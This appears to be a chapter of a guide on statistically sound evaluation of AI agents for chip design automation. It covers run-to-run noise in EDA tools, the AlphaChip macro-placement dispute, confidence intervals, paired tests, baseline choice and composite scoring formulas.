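A language model chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, and one different word early in an attempt can lead the agent to a different circuit a hundred tool calls later. Setting a seed would make these choices repeatable, but companies that sell access to models online often don't allow this. Some evaluators instead lower the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. Liparulo and Pierri (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling*, found that this hardly changes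 the average score. Their benchmark measures the share of expected commands that an agent issues correctly in a tool for assembling hardware components. Gemma 4 26B averaged 89.6% at temperature zero and 88.1% at its default temperature. Averages don't show whether individual runs became more alike, so an evaluator still has to repeat runs at temperature zero.

EDA tools that use random numbers add variation of their own. Many let the user set a seed, so that the same input gives the same output.

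Even in deterministic tools, which use no random numbers, a tiny change in the input can change the output a lot. *A Machine Learning Approach to Improving Timing Consistency* (Chhabria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls EDA tools inherently noisy and gives the example of a buffer inserted between two gates. The wire's route and delay depend on whether the buffer lands in the same row as the gates or in another row. All later steps then start from a slightly different circuit. Nearly any edit by an agent, even a useless one, can set off such changes.

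A result in the same paper may indicate the size of this effect. The researchers gave a timing optimizer the exact wire data from a finished layout instead of the usual estimates. Slack improved on most designs but worsened on two, by 0.03 and 0.04 nanoseconds. Better information should not make a circuit slower, so noise is a likely explanation. A gain of a few hundredths of a nanosecond on one design is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

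### How large the noise is

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) measured run-to-run variation directly in a December 2025 version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They placed the memory macros of the Ariane processor in the ASAP7 process, with a clock period of 0.9 nanoseconds.

Google's placer uses reinforcement learning to learn by trial and error where macros should go. It ran nine times, three times with each of three seeds. Simulated annealing moves macros at random and keeps mostly the moves that help, accepting fewer harmful ones as the search goes on. It ran ten times, each with a different seed. Cadence's tools then completed each layout.

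The table shows the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run is from the average, as a percentage of the average. The shortest clock period is calculated from the reported WNS.

| Measure | Google's placer, nine runs | Simulated annealing, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Cell area | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Routed wirelength | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Shortest clock period | 2.8% | 2.0% |
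| TNS | 55% | 36% |

A 1% change in power would stand out from this noise, but a 20% change in TNS would not. Published gains in TNS therefore need far more repeated runs to confirm than gains in power or area.

Setting a seed did not make Google's placer repeatable. Three runs with the same seed gave shortest clock periods of 1,028, 1,062 and 1,098 picoseconds. In two other runs on the same machine, with the same seed and netlist, one learned to place the macros and the other never did.

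Noise can also produce rare, large outliers. Before placement, a separate program groups the small logic cells into clusters. Cheng and colleagues tried five seeds for this grouping step and then ran simulated annealing on each result. Four of the layouts could run at about 1,000 picoseconds, but the fifth needed 1,298, even though its power was almost the same and its estimated placement quality only slightly worse. An evaluator who ran the method once could have gotten the fifth layout and judged the method 30% slower than it usually is.

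For the deterministic placers in the study, changing the clock period by 1 picosecond, or the chip's width by one site (the smallest step by which a cell can move sideways), was enough to produce a different layout. The researchers did not measure how much the quality changed. Three releases of Cadence's placer gave TNS values of −129, −197 and −146 nanoseconds on the same design, which gives some indication. Some of that difference may reflect real changes to the program, but the range is similar to the range between seeds in simulated annealing. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a tool without a seed has no noise.

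### The dispute over Google's macro placer

These measurements come from a long dispute over whether Google's placer beats older methods. The dispute is the best documented of its kind in the field, although it doesn't involve a language model.

Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that their system could place macros in under six hours, as well as or better than human engineers. The system, later named AlphaChip, minimizes a proxy cost, which is a weighted sum of estimated wirelength, cell density and routing congestion. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues published a first assessment, in which simulated annealing and human experts did better than Google's system.

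In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, replied that the assessment had not run their method as published. They objected mainly that it left out pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first. In their own experiment on Ariane, a system without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one produced in six. They compared the omission to testing a version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that had never seen a game.

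They also objected to the assessment's computing power. It used about a twentieth as many collectors, which try out placements and record the results. They argue that it also stopped training too early on all four designs with available training curves, and they consider 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes unrepresentative of modern chips.

The updated assessment changed most of these conditions:

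| | Google's *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 48 hours on 20 blocks | None | Google's released pre-trained model, and separate pre-training by the assessors |
| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Cheng and colleagues also trained for 400 rounds, twice the number suggested in Google's code repository. They argue that eight GPUs are enough because their runs process the same number of examples per training step as Google's did.

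Both sides cite the same 2022 paper by Google researchers on this point. Goldie and colleagues use it to show that more GPUs lead to better placements. But that experiment used at most eight GPUs, the same number as the assessment, so it doesn't show that 16 would have produced better placements.

Under the new conditions, Cheng and colleagues compared the pre-trained AlphaChip with simulated annealing on three designs in three processes. By their count, simulated annealing had the lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, while AlphaChip had the better TNS in six. These counts are weak evidence, because if the methods were equally good, one of them would still win at least six of nine cases about half the time. The cases are also not independent, since in every process simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost on the same two designs and a version of Google's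 placer had the lowest on the third.

The repeated runs give firmer evidence, but only about Google's placer without pre-training, a version Google considers unfair to test. On Ariane, simulated annealing produced 11% shorter wires on average and a lower proxy cost, and both differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Its average TNS was also better, −94 nanoseconds against −160, but a 95% interval for that difference just includes zero. Cheng and colleagues describe the differences in final chip quality as statistically significant, but their data clearly support this for wirelength and not for TNS.

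The two groups' results on pre-training conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that the untrained system reached a good placement of Ariane about as quickly as the pre-trained one. On a version of the design four times as large, however, the untrained system failed to learn, while Google's pre-trained model came within 2% of simulated annealing's proxy cost.

A finding from single runs can also disappear in later runs. The 2023 assessment reported up to 10% shorter wires when Google's placer received clusters based on an initial layout from another tool. In the update, the run that used an initial layout had 3% to 8% longer wires than the four runs without one. The software version, training length and process had also changed, so noise is only one possible explanation. Goldie and colleagues ran a similar test on one of their own chip blocks and saw no harm from removing the initial layout.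 Without it, TNS was 5% worse and wirelength was 1% better. They report one value for each condition, and on Ariane a 5% change in TNS would be far too small to interpret.

Google's strongest evidence comes from its own chips. In a blind comparison on 20 blocks, engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to one commercial placer's by 13 to 4 and to another's by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Google used 25 AlphaChip layouts in its Trillium processor. These results are good evidence that the method was useful at Google, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison, which did not include simulated annealing. Running the pre-trained version five or ten times per case on the public designs would do more to settle the question than further argument about the settings.

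### How much agents vary

In AIChipBench, Wang and colleagues had four agents attempt the same 16 instances of the decoder tasks three times each, giving 64 groups of three attempts. The evaluator accepted all three designs in 27 groups, none in 11, and one or two in the other 26. In those 26 groups (41%), a single attempt could have either passed or failed.

The agents' results were still far from random. The counts imply that between 56% and 69% of these attempts passed. If every attempt had been equally likely to pass, between 41 and 47 of the 64 groups would have had both passes and failures. Some instances were consistently easy or hard for a particular agent, and more attempts on those add little information. An evaluator who wants an agent's average over many tasks should usually add tasks before adding attempts. Repeated attempts are needed to measure reliability on one task, since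 a high pass@k can hide poor reliability.

How much scores vary also depends on the agent's setup. Liparulo and Pierri ran three models twice in each of 16 setups, which differed in their prompts and tool descriptions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation between the two runs was 0.025 for Gemma 4 26B, 0.051 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.059 for the small Gemma 4 E4B. In the worst case, two runs of Gemma 4 E4B with the same setup must have differed by about 0.7. The prompt in that setup included worked examples, which often made this model stop issuing commands. Such a large difference suggests that the model stopped in one run and not in the other, so two runs can't show how often it stops. Liparulo and Pierri nevertheless take the outlier as confirmation that the effect of worked examples is genuine.

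They also repeated the best and worst setups of two models ten times:

| Model and setup | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, best | 0.973 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 4 26B, worst | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best | 0.495 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, worst | 0.034 | 0.109 |

In the last row, nine of the ten runs scored close to zero, so the tenth must have scored about 0.34. An evaluator who saw only that run would have estimated the setup's average score at ten times its actual value. These tasks take only a few commands each, and variation may well be larger in attempts that last for hours.

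### What a few attempts can show

A confidence interval expresses how uncertain a pass rate is. For small numbers of attempts, the Wilson interval works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula, which can give limits below 0% or above 100%. With p as the observed pass rate, n as the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

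If an agent passes two of four attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate runs from 15% to 85%, so the result doesn't show whether the agent usually fails or usually passes. Even if it passes all four, the interval still runs from 51% to 100%.

Claude Fable 5.1 improved the design in 184 of 384 attempts on AIChipBench's optimization track. This rate (47.9%) is similar, but its interval is much narrower, from 43.0% to 52.9%.

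That interval applies to further attempts on the same four decoders. Per decoder, between 40 and 55 of the 96 designs were improvements. A rough calculation that treats the decoders as a random sample of similar ones gives an interval of 37% to 59%. A buyer with a different decoder should use this wider interval, which 380 further attempts on the same four would hardly narrow.

### Comparing two agents on identical tasks

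Some tasks are much harder than others, so two agents tested on different tasks may score differently only because one got easier tasks. Paired comparison avoids this by giving both agents the same tasks. It looks only at the tasks that exactly one agent passes, because those that both pass or both fail don't show which agent is better.

On AIChipBench's correctness track, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 289 of 472 instances and GPT-6 Astra passed 235. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 111 that GPT-6 Astra failed, and GPT-6 Astra passed 57 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed. If the agents were equally good, each would pass about 84 of the 168 instances that only one of them passed. By McNemar's test, a split as uneven as 111 to 57 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

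The bootstrap estimates how uncertain the size of the difference is:

1. Draw 472 instances at random from the original 472, allowing repeats, and keep both agents' results on each instance together.
2. Calculate the difference between their pass rates in this new sample.
3. Repeat both steps a few thousand times and discard the lowest and highest 2.5% of the differences.

Wang and colleagues did this 2,000 times, drawing separately within each of the twelve tasks. The observed difference was 11.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.5.

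If a benchmark has several attempts per circuit, the bootstrap should resample circuits and keep all of each circuit's attempts together. Resampling attempts separately treats three attempts at one amplifier as attempts at three different amplifiers, which usually makes the confidence interval too narrow.

Giving both versions of a design the same tool seed does not pair them in this way. An edit changes the circuit that the tool's random choices apply to, so the same seed can lead to an unrelated layout. It is better to run each version with several seeds and compare the averages. With deterministic tools, an evaluator can instead shift the clock period or chip width slightly up and down, using the same shifts for both versions.

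### Correcting for many comparisons

The more often a researcher tests for a difference between equally good agents, the more likely at least one false alarm becomes. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent comparisons is 64%.

Wang and colleagues compared their four agents in six pairs and corrected the p-values with Holm's method. Each p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two agents were equally good. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by six, the next by five, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 6.1 points, with a p-value of 0.024, the fourth smallest. That is below the usual limit of 0.05, but multiplying it by three gives 0.073 (allowing for rounding), which is above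 the limit. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 has a p-value of 0.006, which becomes 0.024 and stays below the limit.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper. In another AIChipBench experiment, 16 of 144 intervals excluded zero, when chance alone would produce about seven. Fifteen of the 16 showed lower acceptance under harder test conditions. That makes a real effect likely, but nobody can tell which individual results are false alarms.

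### The best of ten runs

Choosing the best of several noisy runs makes a method look better even if nothing has improved. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the best run beats the average by these amounts:

| Number of runs | Apparent gain of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 25 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2.5% |

An agent that makes ten useless edits, measures each once and reports the best therefore appears to gain about 1.5%. The same effect appears in the ten runs of simulated annealing on Ariane, which differed only in their seeds. Their shortest clock periods averaged 1,007 picoseconds, and the best was 970, or 3.6% shorter than the average.

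An engineer could send the faster layout to the factory, but the gain came from the number of tries, and ten runs of the original design might have produced one just as good. An evaluator should give the baseline the same number of tries and compare the best result from each version. To test whether the agent's edit itself helped, the evaluator should rerun both versions with new seeds and exclude the runs the agent used to choose it. In a noisy flow, the best result from, say, one of ORFS-agent's 25-run rounds will usually look better than a repeat of the same settings with new seeds.

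### How many runs a claimed gain needs

For timing, power and area, the required number depends on the claimed gain g and the standard deviation s between runs, both as percentages:

runs of each version ≈ 16 · (s/g)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of that size, with a 5% false-alarm rate. With simulated annealing on Ariane, the shortest clock period varied by 2%, so detecting a 2% gain takes 16 runs of each version, and a 1% gain takes 64. A 20% gain in TNS takes about 50. For a 1% gain in power, the formula gives less than one run, but five runs of each version are a sensible minimum, because fewer give a poor estimate of the noise and are likely to miss outliers.

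When an agent works on many designs, the evaluator can calculate the gain on each design and average the results. Detecting an average gain of g then needs about 8 · (s/g)² designs, where s is the standard deviation of the gains across designs. If s is 6 percentage points, detecting an average gain of 3% needs about 32 designs.

For pass rates in a paired comparison, the formula is

tasks ≈ 8 · d/g²

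where d is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the agents passes, and g is the difference in pass rates, both as fractions. In AIChipBench, any two agents disagreed on about 35% of instances. A difference of 10 points then needs about 280 tasks, and one of 5 points about 1,120. With its 472 instances, the benchmark can reliably detect differences of about 8 points. Most chip-design benchmarks have far fewer tasks, so a lead of 2 or 3 points on them is rarely meaningful.

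When the budget allows too few attempts, extra tool runs are usually a poor substitute. Suppose an agent's final designs vary by 3% between attempts and the tool adds 2% of noise. With four attempts and one tool run on each design, the average is uncertain by √(3²/4 + 2²/4) = 1.8%. Running the tool five times on each design lowers this to 1.6%, while adding four more attempts with one tool run each lowers it to 1.3%. Extra tool runs are worthwhile mainly when they cost much less than another attempt, or when the tool's noise is larger than the agent's.

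## Choosing what to compare the agent with

The choice of baseline can change the size of a reported improvement by a factor of twenty. *ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to tune the settings of the OpenROAD flow. In an expanded version of the paper, the agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the wires in its layouts are 19.9% shorter than with the default settings and 7.5% shorter than with the same agent running on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. They are 1.0% shorter than with a conventional optimizer, which is the only one of the three comparisons that tests whether the task needs a language model.

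### Default settings

The people who maintain a flow choose default settings that work on many circuits, so almost any search can find better ones for a particular circuit. For example, an agent might get 50 runs of the flow to shorten a circuit's clock period. The evaluator would also give 50 runs to random search, which picks settings blindly, and repeat both searches five times.

| Method | Tool runs | Shortest clock period in each repeat (ps) | Average (ps) |
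|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 1 | not repeated | 1,000 |
| Random search | 50 | 895, 898, 900, 902, 905 | 900 |
| Agent | 50 | 893, 897, 901, 904, 905 | 900 |

The agent and random search both beat the default settings by 10%, so the gain comes from trying 50 settings, not from the agent's choices. Random search is a strong baseline when it gets this many tries. If 5% of all settings reach 900 picoseconds, 50 random tries have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% chance of including at least one of them, while 10 tries have only a 40% chance. The agent could still be useful if it usually reached 900 picoseconds within 10 runs. To check this, the evaluator has to record the best result after every run, not just at the end.

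### AuDoPEDA and the meaning of "up to"

AuDoPEDA is an agent that rewrites OpenROAD's source code instead of tuning its settings. Ghose, Jang and colleagues (2026) built it on OpenAI's Codex and describe it in *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents*. The agent first documents the code and maps which parts depend on each other. It uses the documentation, the map and research papers to plan a change, then edits the code, compiles it and runs the flow. It rejects any change that fails a test, adds DRC violations or worsens the WNS beyond a set limit.

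The paper reports up to 5.9% shorter wires and up to 10.0% shorter clock periods than with an unmodified copy of OpenROAD and the same flow settings. Each figure is the best result on any design. One edit to the placement code changed wirelength by between −6.0% and +1.9% on the 12 designs with results for both versions. The average change was −2.1%, and wirelength increased on two designs. Applying the same edit to every design strengthens the experiment, because the edit has to work on circuits that the agent wasn't tuning for.

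For the clock period, the researchers made the targets harder to meet and tested a second change on four designs:

| Design | Cut in clock target | Shortest period, unmodified (ns) | Shortest period, modified (ns) | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 | 15% | 3.59 | 3.43 | 4.6% |
| ariane136 | 50% | 3.78 | 3.41 | 10.0% |
| bp_fe | 15% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 3.4% |
| swerv_wrapper | 15% | 2.19 | 2.16 | 1.4% |

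The 10.0% comes from the one design whose target the researchers halved. The other three gained 3.1% on average, which is close to the run-to-run noise that Cheng and colleagues measured in a different flow.

The AuDoPEDA paper does not compare its code edits with tuned settings. In the ORFS-agent experiments, a conventional optimizer shortened clock periods by 15% on average without changing the source code. The circuits and targets were different, but the result suggests that tuning might achieve as much as AuDoPEDA's edits. A better experiment would tune the settings of both the original and the edited code with equal budgets.

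### ORFS-agent and the 40% saving

The main baseline for ORFS-agent is OR-AutoTuner, OpenROAD's own tuner, which uses Bayesian optimization. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try.

After each round of parallel flow runs, the agent reads the results and writes settings for the next round. If a run times out before routing finishes, the agent uses the estimates made after the clock tree stage. In the smaller experiment it tunes four parameters: the clock target, how densely to fill the chip, an extra density margin for placement, and the share of late paths the tool should try to repair. The larger experiment adds eight more, including the spacing between cells, limits on the use of routing layers, and the size of flip-flop groups in the clock tree.

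The circuits are the Ibex processor, an AES encryption core and a JPEG compressor, each in the SKY130 and ASAP7 processes. The table shows the 12-parameter results as fractions of the default result, averaged over the six cases. Each column comes from a separate search for the best value of that measure, and lower is better.

| Method | Runs | Wirelength | Shortest clock period | Average of both |
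|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-AutoTuner | 1,000 | 0.809 | 0.850 | 0.878 |
| ORFS-agent, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 600 | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
| ORFS-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 600 | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.855 |
| ORFS-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 600 | 0.802 | 0.841 | 0.854 |

In their later roadmap, Ghose and colleagues say ORFS-agent reaches equal quality in roughly 40% fewer iterations than Bayesian optimization. The 40% comes from budgets the researchers fixed in advance, 600 iterations for the agent and 1,000 for Bayesian optimization. It would be a measured saving only if Bayesian optimization had needed all 1,000, and the paper doesn't report the quality it had reached after 600. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, the quality also wasn't equal, because the agent's wires were 7% longer than those from Bayesian optimization.

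The four-parameter experiment is a fairer test because the agent and the tuner each had 375 runs. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no optimization tools, the agent produced wires 0.9% to 1.5% shorter than the tuner's in all six cases. Testing without the tools matters because the full ORFS-agent can call Bayesian optimization itself, so a win would show only that a language model can add something to such an optimizer.

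The agent and the conventional optimizer it is compared with must have the same objective as well as the same budget. When OR-AutoTuner optimized only for wirelength, it produced an Ibex layout in ASAP7 with a clock period 2.4 times the default. ORFS-agent avoided this, possibly because the results it read included clock periods. An evaluator could give the conventional optimizer the same advantage by adding a penalty for long clock periods to its objective.

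The 12-parameter results also agree more closely than independent runs should. In 20 repeats with Claude Sonnet 3.5 on one circuit, wirelength varied by about 5%, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over the tuner is between 0.7% and 1.1% in all six cases. Its wirelengths after 200 runs are also within 0.2% of the tuner's final ones in every case. That would imply it needs 80% fewer runs, but such close agreement is hard to explain by chance. In the 20 repeats, every wirelength for Kimi K2.5 is 0.981 times the matching one for Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the Kimi figures were probably calculated, not measured. The code is public, and someone should rerun the comparison before anyone relies on a 1% lead.

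### Other tests with equal budgets

In *StateTune*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave six methods the same computing time to tune 19 parameters of a Cadence flow. They scored each method by hypervolume, which grows as a method finds better trade-offs between timing, power and area. CROP, an earlier tuner based on a language model, did worse than random search on four of the six test cases.

StateTune, the researchers' own agent, stores rules about which settings work and activates a strict rule only after at least 12 completed runs support it. Using Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, it came first on all six cases. Its lead over the best conventional optimizer was 34% on one case and between 0.7% and 4.8% on the other five. On one of those five, its average over three repeats (1,660) was below Bayesian optimization's single result (1,780), so the small leads are uncertain.

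The budget can also decide which method wins. *MicroEvo* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for choosing a processor's basic parameters, such as cache sizes. With 20 simulations, LEMOE, which uses a language model, scored a hypervolume of 0.675, against 0.620 for Bayesian optimization. With 45 simulations, LEMOE had barely improved, to 0.679, while Bayesian optimization had reached 0.709. Evaluators should therefore publish results at several budgets, so that teams can choose a method based on how many simulations they can run.

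Both methods should also start from the same settings. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested a language model that suggested settings for training other machine-learning models. The model led early because its prompt included the default configuration. A conventional search that started from the same configuration caught up within a few tries and then overtook it. The study didn't test chip design, but chip-design agents usually receive the default settings too, so the conventional optimizer should try those first.

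### Human designs and other agents

A comparison with a human design can show whether an agent's work is good enough to use. Ghose and colleagues compare an agent's macro placements with a human's on two designs in their roadmap. The agent had better timing on both, with a total negative slack (TNS) of −32.7 nanoseconds against the human's −46.8 on the Ariane processor and −139.7 against −321.9 on a larger design. Its wires were 5% shorter than the human's on Ariane and 4% longer on the larger design. The better of two commercial tools had wires 10% to 14% shorter than the agent's, but worse timing. The Ariane timing result is weak evidence because the comparison uses only one layout per method and TNS varies so much between runs.

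A human baseline is also hard to interpret without knowing what the engineer was trying to achieve and how long they had. Xiong and colleagues report that MicroEvo found a version of the XiangShan processor with 8.6% better energy efficiency than an expert's design. But they selected the agent's most efficient version, and the expert may have cared more about speed. A fair test would give more than one engineer the same goal, tools and time as the agent.

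Comparing two agents helps a buyer choose between them, but not decide whether to use an agent at all. For example, beating CROP means little on the four cases where random search also beat it. Li and colleagues had to write their own version of CROP because its developers hadn't released code for this flow. A reimplementation can perform worse than the original, so evaluators should use the original code where it exists or ask its developers to check the new version.

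### Hardware knowledge or good search

An agent that beats a conventional optimizer may understand the hardware, or it may just be good at searching. The difference matters for a new kind of chip, where knowledge of the hardware could save many runs. *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo, September 2026) is the most direct test. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to design an AI accelerator by setting 15 parameters, with the goal of running nine matrix multiplications as fast as possible within a fixed chip area.

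One version of the agent saw the names of the parameters, such as cache size or number of cores, and of the simulator results. The other saw the same parameters as unnamed variables from 0 to 1, and the results were also unnamed. Both versions used the same simulator and chose from the same possible designs. In half of the runs, a second agent, the critic, reviewed the search after each turn and suggested where to look next.

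| Parameters | Critic | Runs | Best time (µs) | Average of each run's best (µs) | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | No | 6 | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Named | Yes | 6 | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous | Yes | 6 | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous | No | 5 | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |

Without a critic, the agent that saw parameter names found designs that were 12.3% faster on average than those found by the agent with anonymous parameters, and it used 70% fewer simulations. The experiment did not equalize the number of simulations, but this makes the result more convincing, since the agent with anonymous parameters ran more and still did worse.

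Sharan and colleagues conclude that hardware knowledge and criticism can partly replace each other, on the grounds that the critic recovered most of the gap for the agent with anonymous parameters. The critic closed 77% of the gap in the best runs but only 39% on average. They call the findings preliminary because they had only five or six runs per condition.

The prompt with names also listed a default value for every parameter, while the anonymous prompt listed none. In the hyperparameter study, the language model's head start came entirely from such defaults. But the sample answer in the anonymous prompt contained two values that also appear in the best design from one of the anonymous runs, which may have helped that agent. A repeat of the experiment should give both versions the same defaults and sample answer, and include a conventional optimizer, which this study lacked.

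The agent's best design was 5.4% faster than a simulation of the human-designed Nvidia H200. That comparison is a poor measure of the agent's skill, because the H200 has to run many other workloads, while the agent optimized for only nine calculations.

Without information about the task, language models are not reliably good optimizers. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, gave three models 50 tries to find the minimum of unknown functions. CMA-ES, a conventional optimizer, beat the models on an average of 35 functions from a standard set of 48 with five variables. The models mostly searched close to the best point they had found. They did better on functions with many good solutions, winning 82 of 100.

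ORFS-agent also tests the effect of hiding information, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the Ibex processor. Removing details of the manufacturing process from the prompt made the wires 2.6% longer, and removing details of the circuit made them 1.5% longer. Both increases are within the variation between repeats. Removing both sets of details made the wires 9% longer, but all six numbers reported for that test are identical to those for the four-parameter version without tools, so they may come from a different experiment.

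*ArchEval v0.5* (2026) separates what agents already know from their skill at searching by taking away the feedback that search depends on. Agents could improve processor designs with a full harness, but were much less reliable when they had only the simulator's code and had to build their own experiments, or had no simulator at all. Evaluators could run a simple version of this test on the OpenROAD flow by comparing the agent's first 25 settings, chosen before it has seen any results, with 25 small random changes to the defaults. The agent can't search without results, so any advantage would have to come from what it already knows.

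## Combining measures into a score and counting the cost

Evaluators usually compare two agents on several measures, and each agent may be ahead on some of them. To rank the agents, evaluators have to decide how far a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. The scoring formula expresses that decision, and a different formula can reverse the ranking.

### Gates, sums and products

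A gate, like each of the five in AIChipBench, rejects a design that fails it, however good the design is otherwise. Gates suit requirements such as correct function, where other strengths can't make up for a failure. But they don't distinguish a near miss from a total failure, and they can't rank the designs that pass.

HQI is based on a weighted sum of area and delay, while ICLayout-Bench uses a weighted product, with the weights as exponents. A value near zero pulls a product towards zero, but the other measures can make up for it in a sum.

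Nova-Silicon's floorplanning study from November 2026 uses a product:

Q = 100 · c^0.35 · t^0.50 · l^0.10 · s^0.05

Here c is the score for congestion (whether the wires fit), t for timing, l for wirelength and s for free space, each from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A layout with bad congestion and decent scores elsewhere might have c = 0.2, t = 0.8, l = 0.9 and s = 0.7.

- Product: 100 · 0.569 · 0.894 · 0.990 · 0.982 = 49.5
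- Sum with the same weights: 100 · (0.070 + 0.400 + 0.090 + 0.035) = 59.5

If c falls to 0.02, the product drops to 22 but the sum only to 53. A chip whose wires don't fit can't be built, so the product is the better choice here.

When a score compares designs with a reference, another advantage of products is that the choice of reference doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose one design has an area of 100 and a delay of 20, and another has an area of 200 and a delay of 12. A weighted sum divides each area and delay by the reference's value and adds the ratios, here with weights of one half, so lower is better. If the reference has an area of 100 and a delay of 20, the sums are 1.0 and 1.3, and the first design is better. If the reference has an area of 200 and a delay of 10, the sums are 1.25 and 1.10, and the second design is better. The product of area and delay is lower for the first design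 with any reference, because changing the reference multiplies both designs' products by the same number.

### The floorplanning study

*Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning* (2026), by the Nova-Silicon Team, is the source of the company's claim that one of its agents scored about 1.9 times as high as GPT-6 Astra. The agents had to position 99 macros in an L-shaped area of 14.1 square millimetres. The macros fill 71% of that area. A fixed flow then built the power grid, placed about 235,000 smaller cells, estimated the routing and calculated the timing. It stopped before building the clock tree and doing detailed routing.

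The team converts each measured problem z, such as the length of the wires, into a score between 0 and 1:

d = 1 / (1 + z/h)

The constant h is the value that scores 0.5. For overflow, the amount by which the demand for wires exceeds the available space, h is 2,000. A layout with an overflow of 2,000 therefore scores 0.5, and one with 18,000 scores 0.1. The congestion score c combines the total overflow with its peak and the share of the chip affected.

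The table shows the scores out of 100. A layout with macros that overlap or lie outside the chip scores zero, as does a failure to deliver a finished placement.

| System | Layouts | Congestion | Timing | Average Q | Best Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1 | 94.17 | 93.51 | 91.88 | 91.88 |
| Nova-SI, the company's agent | 8 | 34.67 | 79.68 | 57.97 | 81.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 4 | 13.87 | 59.45 | 31.17 | 64.75 |
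| GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex | 4 | 7.59 | 39.89 | 22.73 | 38.37 |
| GLM-5.3 in zcode | 4 | 3.23 | 44.49 | 18.92 | 22.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in DeepSeek Harness | 4 | 4.44 | 34.58 | 16.18 | 39.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash in zcode | 4 | 2.92 | 36.57 | 15.52 | 27.88 |
| GLM-5.3, access to files only | 4 | 5.27 | 29.94 | 15.25 | 43.39 |

Two further models with access to files only scored zero on every layout.

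The weights in the formula poorly reflect how much each component affects the score. Wirelength and free space together have 15% of the weight but hardly affect the ranking. The human's layout has 20.3 metres of wire and GLM-5.3-Flash's average 35.5 metres, yet the two components together lower the model's score by only about 1% relative to the human's. The effect is small because h for wirelength is 180 metres, far more than any agent's average. Congestion and timing account for almost all the differences in score. An evaluator should check how much each component varies between real designs before choosing its weight.

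Individual scores overlap more than the averages suggest. Nova-SI's eight layouts scored between 39.01 and 81.09. Three of GPT-6 Astra's four layouts scored below that range, but its best scored 64.75, higher than six of Nova-SI's eight. A rank test on the twelve scores gives a p-value of 0.11, so the gap could still be due to chance. The Nova-SI layouts are also weaker evidence than eight independent runs, because they come from a collection assembled afterwards and may share earlier work.

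### Layouts that score zero

Nine of the 12 layouts from agents that could only access files were invalid. One invalid layout had an overflow of 1, compared with 142 for the human reference, but 53 of its 99 macros lay outside the chip. Without the gate, it would have had a nearly perfect congestion score.

These failures are partly due to a lack of access to design data. In two cases that the Nova-Silicon team examined, the agent reported that it couldn't read the design's binary files, so it guessed the macros' dimensions or the chip's boundary. In one of them, it estimated the total macro area at 4.77 square millimetres when the real figure was 10.04.

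Leaving the failures out of the averages would have been worse. GLM-5.3 with only file access would then average 20.33, more than the 18.92 it averaged with the full set of tools. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which let one placement run into its own six-hour limit, would rise from 16.18 to 21.58 and overtake GLM-5.3. An evaluator should count every attempt in the average and report the number of failures separately.

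### Does the ranking depend on the formula?

The Nova-Silicon team recalculated the scores with other settings:

| Change | Combinations | Nova-SI's lead over the best other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Halve or double the weights | 81 | 23.0 to 27.4 points |
| Halve or double the half-mark constants | 2,187 | 22.3 to 30.4 points |
| Leave out one part of the score | 14 | 17.0 to 28.9 points |

Nova-SI stayed first every time, although some of the other agents changed places when the half-mark constants changed.

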